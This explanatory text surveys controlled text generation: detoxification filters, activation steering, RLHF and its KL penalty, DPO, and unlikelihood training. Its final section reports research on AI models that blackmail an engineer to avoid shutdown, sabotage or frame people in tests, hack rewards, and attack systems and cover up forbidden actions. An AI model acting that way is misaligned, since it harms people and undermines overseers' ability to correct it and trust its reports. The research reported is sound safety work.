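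An early version of GeDi's toxicity filter sometimes ended the text in the middle of a sentence. Krause and colleagues suggest that the classifier couldn't give a high probability that a text was harmless until the text had ended, so ending early raised the score. They fixed this by setting a high starting probability that the text was harmless.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues compared PPLM with a much simpler filter on a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The filter generated up to four drafts and kept the first that a separate classifier rated as almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic if none qualified. They generated 25 continuations of each opening and counted how often Perspective scored at least one above 0.5 for toxicity. After toxic openings, this happened 87% of the time with the plain model, 76% with PPLM and 31% with the filter.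 After harmless openings, the figures were 44%, 25% and 5%.

Reranking did little to control topic in the PPLM experiments, but here the goal was to avoid something fairly rare, so a few drafts usually included one without it. When the base model often produces the wanted attribute anyway, filtering finished drafts is the obvious thing to try before PPLM.

Adding PPLM and removing toxic documents from the training data brought the figures down to 8% and 1%. Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen, but the automatic scores no longer measured the remaining toxicity well. After strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the texts that Perspective still rated as very likely toxic to be harmless. For the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the texts scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

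Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured how this kind of error affects the model's perplexity, which is higher the worse the model predicts real text. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English, their term for tweets without markers of African-American English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minority identities. The unguided model's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. As they increased GeDi's weight, that ratio grew to nearly 400.

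The labels are the main cause. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mark it as toxic, and many abusive comments name the minorities they attack. A classifier trained on such labels learns to associate both the dialect and mentions of minorities with toxicity, and guided decoding then steers away from both. Part of the rise in perplexity probably reflects the difference between the website comments used to train the classifiers and the tweets used in the test, rather than bias.

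More than 80% of human annotators also found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the opening than plain GPT-2's. This is compatible with the good ratings Krause and colleagues reported for toxicity and language quality, because a well-written, harmless text can still change the subject. Welbl and colleagues' raters saw little loss of quality, but their study did not include GeDi.

Perplexity can also fail to reveal this kind of harm. Welbl and colleagues prove that a filter accepting at least a share ε of drafts can raise the average loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n. If the filter accepts a quarter of drafts and the text has 100 tokens, the limit is only 0.014, so the filter could reject nearly every text about women with little effect on the loss.

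### Adding fixed vectors to activations

Later research kept PPLM's idea of changing activations but dropped the gradient search at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, class PPLM as an early form of activation steering, one that works out a new change for each input. Most later methods reuse a single vector. The simplest recipe takes the model's average activation over texts that have the attribute, subtracts the average over texts that lack it, and adds the difference w to the activation h at each token:

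h ← h + α · w

This approach adds almost no computation at generation time. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) traces it to Turner and colleagues (2023), who compared activations on opposing prompts, and Rimsky and colleagues (2024), who averaged the differences over many examples to get a more stable vector.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such vectors with prompting on 500 concepts, using the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. Prompting averaged 0.894, low-rank adapters 0.615 and the simple difference vector 0.239. Increasing α made answers less relevant with every steering method.

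Vectors from sparse autoencoders scored only 0.165. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to describe activations as combinations of a few features, each with its own vector. The low score was partly due to the choice of features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) nearly tripled the scores by choosing features for their effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came close to the scores of the benchmark's low-rank adapters by using labelled data to select and name features. Neither method matched prompting.

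Heyman and Vandeputte outperformed prompting on AxBench. They measured how a prompt changes a model's activations and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas a fixed vector has the same strength at every token. They therefore trained a small function to set the strength at each token and layer to imitate the effect of a prompt. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, this scored 1.120 against 1.075 for prompting. With the smaller Gemma, it scored 0.871 against 0.731, but the answers became noticeably less relevant. The method needs successful prompted answers to learn from.

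It did not consistently beat prompting on instructions about format, such as how many sections to write. The larger Gemma followed 71.9% of these instructions with the best steering method, 85.7% with a prompt, and 87.6% with both. With a version that steers at only one layer, the model followed 66.1% without the prompt and 93.1% with it.

Fixed vectors also lacked precision in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, a difference vector scored 2.92 out of 4 on broad emotional targets such as high enthusiasm, close to a plain prompt's 3.18. But on exact targets, such as using the word "hooray", the vector scored 0.08 and the prompt 2.99.

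Vectors may have an advantage over written instructions when a user tries to undo the steering. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained interventions to suppress a concept as well as to promote it. The suppression kept working under hostile prompts that overcame a written instruction to avoid the concept.

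## Steering by training: human feedback and other objectives

Guided decoding adds computation for every token generated. Training instead changes the model's weights beforehand, so that ordinary sampling produces the desired kind of text. Of the training methods Weng covers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has since become the most important.

### Scoring a finished text

Next-token training does not score finished texts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues object that it does not distinguish inventing a fact from picking the wrong synonym. The model also always continues text from its data during training but continues its own text in use, so an early mistake can leave it continuing text unlike any it was trained on.

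Reinforcement learning can use one score for the whole text. The simplest method, REINFORCE, which Ranzato and colleagues applied to text in 2015, draws an output y from the model for an input x, computes its score R(y), and moves the weights in the direction

R(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where π is the model in training. The score itself needs no gradient, so it can come from any program or person. Paulus and colleagues (2017) subtracted the score of the greedy output. If a sampled summary scores 0.4 and the greedy one 0.3, training makes the sampled one more probable. If it scores 0.2, training makes it less probable.

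The early scores were mostly BLEU and ROUGE, which measure word overlap. Sentences can share every word and still differ in meaning, as "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" do. Stiennon and colleagues reported that ROUGE agreed with human judges about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from ordinary fine-tuned models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from their best kind of model.

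### RLHF step by step

RLHF replaces word overlap with a prediction of what people would choose. Weng follows two OpenAI papers, the one by Stiennon and colleagues and its predecessor, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019). The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect choices. The model writes several outputs for the same input, and a person picks the best. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four outputs at a time, Stiennon and colleagues two.
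2. Fit a reward model. This is a language model with a new last layer that produces a single number, r(x, y). For a preferred output y₁ and a rejected one y₀, its loss is L = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
3. Fine-tune the language model by reinforcement learning on R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / p(y | x)], where p is the base model.

The function σ turns a difference in reward into the probability that a person prefers the first output. A difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, so the loss is 0.31 if the person preferred the first output and 1.31 if not. The loss depends only on differences in reward, so both teams fixed the zero point of the scale afterwards. Ziegler and colleagues had first asked people for ratings from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted as the model changed.

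The second term in step 3 is the KL penalty. The log-ratio, averaged over the model's outputs, is the KL divergence, which measures how far π has moved from p. Stiennon and colleagues measured this divergence from a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries.

Weng's account of the data collection differs from Ziegler and colleagues' paper in two details. She writes that two of the four outputs came from the base model and two from the model in training, but Ziegler and colleagues used that mix to measure progress. She also writes that they spread the labelling evenly over training, but they scheduled three quarters of the later labels for the first half.

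### What the two experiments found

Ziegler and colleagues used human feedback to fine-tune a 774-million-parameter GPT-2. In two of the tasks, the model learned from 5,000 human choices to continue book excerpts in a happy or a vividly descriptive style. Labellers preferred its text to the untuned model's for 88% of excerpts on the happy task and 86% on the descriptive one, and training on 20,000 choices did no better. On the happy task, they also preferred its text 77% of the time to that of a model trained to score well on a sentiment classifier for product reviews, a different domain from books.

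Summarising was harder. The table shows how often labellers preferred the model trained on 60,000 choices to each alternative.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

The summarisation model beat people 96% of the time but lost to three copied sentences. It had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. In a check of 30 texts of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, against 8 and 19 for ordinary fine-tuning. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers also used copying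 as a quick test of accuracy.

Stiennon and colleagues put much more effort into the labels. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and collected 64,832 choices between summaries of Reddit posts, in large batches. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, fine-tuned without RLHF, the figure was 43%.

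Longer summaries account for about a third of RLHF's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning at 6.7 billion parameters. Even after correcting for length, people preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. The comparison also doesn't account for the thousands of hours of labeling that RLHF required. Stiennon and colleagues could not collect an equal amount of high-quality example summaries, which might have narrowed the gap.

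Their reward model was good at detecting errors that ROUGE misses. When someone swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter version scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

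### What the KL penalty does

The best possible outcome of step 3 has a simple formula. For a fixed input, define

p*(y) = p(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all outputs. Rearranging gives r(y) = β · log[Z · p*(y) / p(y)]. Putting this into R and averaging over the outputs of π leaves

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the optimum is π = p*, which is again the base model's probability times a correction. With β = 1 and log p(a | y) as the reward, this is exactly the Bayes formula that Weng uses to introduce PPLM. The quantity 1/β has the same role as GeDi's weight ω.

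Take two possible outputs with base probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards of 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, the second is multiplied by e² ≈ 7.39:

0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48, which rescale to 0.35 and 0.65.

At β = 0.1 the factor is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, and the probabilities become 0.0002 and 0.9998. The first output, which the base model made more likely, now almost never appears.

That is fine if the reward is right. But suppose there is a third output, a string of gibberish with a base probability of one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a 3. At β = 0.5 its weight is 0.000001 × e⁶ ≈ 0.0004, so it almost never appears. At β = 0.1 its weight is 0.000001 × e³⁰ ≈ 10.7 million, against about 4,400 for the good output, so the model produces gibberish 99.96% of the time. The gibberish becomes more likely than the good output when β falls below about 0.16. Errors like this occur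 because a reward model learns from a limited set of outputs and will badly overrate some of the other possible texts.

In an extreme case, Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty and trained the model on the sentiment classifier's score. The model then continued every opening with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive. Adding a bonus for varied output did not help.

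With a weak penalty, the decline is more gradual. Stiennon and colleagues trained models with different values of β and asked people to judge their summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the predicted reward kept rising while people's ratings fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

Fluent output doesn't prove that the reward is right, either. The copied summaries were readable. In another of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model optimised for bad text while staying close to natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after training had finished.

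Choosing β is partly trial and error. For the happy continuations, Ziegler and colleagues instead set a target KL divergence of 10 nats and adjusted β automatically, by up to 2% at a time. Over 24 tokens, 10 nats means that the tuned model gives each token it writes about 1.5 times the base model's probability, on a geometric average. In practice, training stops short of the optimum, so the number of training steps also limits how far the tuned model moves from the base model.

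### Fixing a share, or forbidding a word

A reward rates one text at a time, which makes it awkward to request a property of many texts together, such as that half of all biographies be about women. Khalifa and colleagues address this in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020). They look for the distribution closest to the base model, in KL divergence, among those with the right averages. It has the form

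p*(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(λ · φ(x))

where φ(x) is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise. In their base model, a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, 7.4% of the output was about women. Reaching 50% takes a factor of 0.926 / 0.074 ≈ 12.5, so λ ≈ 2.5. This is also the RLHF optimum for a reward of φ and a β of 0.4. What the method adds is a way to solve for λ from the desired share, including when there are several shares to satisfy at once.

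Sampling from p* directly would again take too many drafts, so a second step trains a new model to imitate it. *Distributional text control* (2021), a short notice by one of the inventors, calls this step "distillation". The new model raised the share of women to 35.6%, well short of half. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) confirmed that the imitation was the weak point. It tested a harder version of the task, in which all the biographies should be of scientists and half of them women. Only 0.14% of the base model's biographies were about female scientists. Using a trained imitation only to write drafts, and keeping about one in a thousand, gave 99.8% scientists and 49.5% women, but writing that many drafts takes a lot of computation.

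Unlikelihood training, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues proposed in 2019, works on single tokens. At each position it adds a penalty for a set C of unwanted ones:

L = −log p(x_t | x_<t) − α · Σ_{c∈C} log(1 − p(c | x_<t))

An unwanted token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30α to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.11α. To reduce repetition, the set C of unwanted tokens can include any token that would complete a phrase already in the text. Models trained this way repeated themselves less and used more distinct words. Unlike CTRL's repetition penalty, this training changes the model's weights, so it needs no special sampling rule. It suits faults that software can detect token by token, but insults often can't be detected that way.

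### From one subsection to the standard method

The survey covers RLHF in one subsection, between reinforcement learning on automatic scores and PPLM. In early 2022, OpenAI used much the same three steps to train InstructGPT to follow a wide range of instructions. Labellers preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, followed in November 2022. In October 2023, Weng described RLHF as a way her team built "default safe behavior" into models, but warned that adversarial prompts could still get past it.

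Training on human feedback probably became popular largely because it is convenient. Labellers can prefer one answer for several reasons without naming any of them, whereas a topic classifier or a control code requires a named attribute. The training also doesn't slow the model down when it generates text, and people who see only that text still benefit.

The procedure was costly and fiddly, however. Reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser took about 320 GPU-days. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It turns the formula for the optimum around, so that the reward is

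r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / p(y | x)] + β · log Z

In the two-output example at β = 0.5, the move from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.35 and 0.65 gives back a reward difference of 0.5 × [log(0.65/0.2) − log(0.35/0.8)] ≈ 1, as it should. Since Z is the same for both outputs, it cancels in the pairwise loss:

L = −log σ(β · log[π(y₁ | x) / p(y₁ | x)] − β · log[π(y₀ | x) / p(y₀ | x)])

Developers can minimise this loss by ordinary gradient descent on a fixed set of choices, with no sampling during training. But if a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap between the two outputs grows. Because the loss depends only on that gap, the preferred output can also lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proposes bringing back a reward model and distilling it into the language model. A fixed dataset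 also lacks choices between the model's latest outputs. Ziegler and colleagues found that such choices helped with summaries, where labellers preferred the resulting model about 65% of the time to one trained on old outputs alone, though the researchers warn that such results were noisy.

For mathematics and programming, developers have increasingly replaced predicted preferences with automatic checks. The reward is 1 if the answer matches or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek's R1 model made this approach widely known in January 2025. An automatic check has no learned errors to exploit, so the model can train against it for much longer. However, a program may pass every test without doing its job, a problem Weng covers in her later post on reward hacking. There is also no such check for qualities like whether a story suits a six-year-old.

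### When training carries over to new situations

Training can only cover a sample of the situations a model will meet. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a resulting failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, models working as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Their safety training had consisted mostly of conversations without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues conclude that outside such conversations the models reverted to what they had learned in pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AI.

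They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, on blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, enlarged | 85 million | about 1% |
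| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action, in scenarios much like the test, helped surprisingly little. Choosing the examples with the reward model Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well, probably because that model was bad at evaluating this kind of situation. The examples that worked explained why the action was right. The advice data is the most informative case, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. Training on this data also gave the best results on a broader audit, where training on test-like dilemmas had helped less. The quality of the data depended heavily on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

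*Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) sets out those principles and describes at length the values and behaviour Anthropic intends. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI behaving well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents also affect what a model learns afterwards. Two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if they were first trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

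These results come from a limited set of tests on one company's small and mid-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating. Low scores can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training to remove knowledge has a similar problem. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous facts seem to hide the facts instead.

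Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), which came from the same company seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, is less hopeful. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues picked out the methods that generalized best and found that the obvious one did not generalize well. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's team now works more on reading models' internal activations, to catch such behaviour as it happens and trace its causes.
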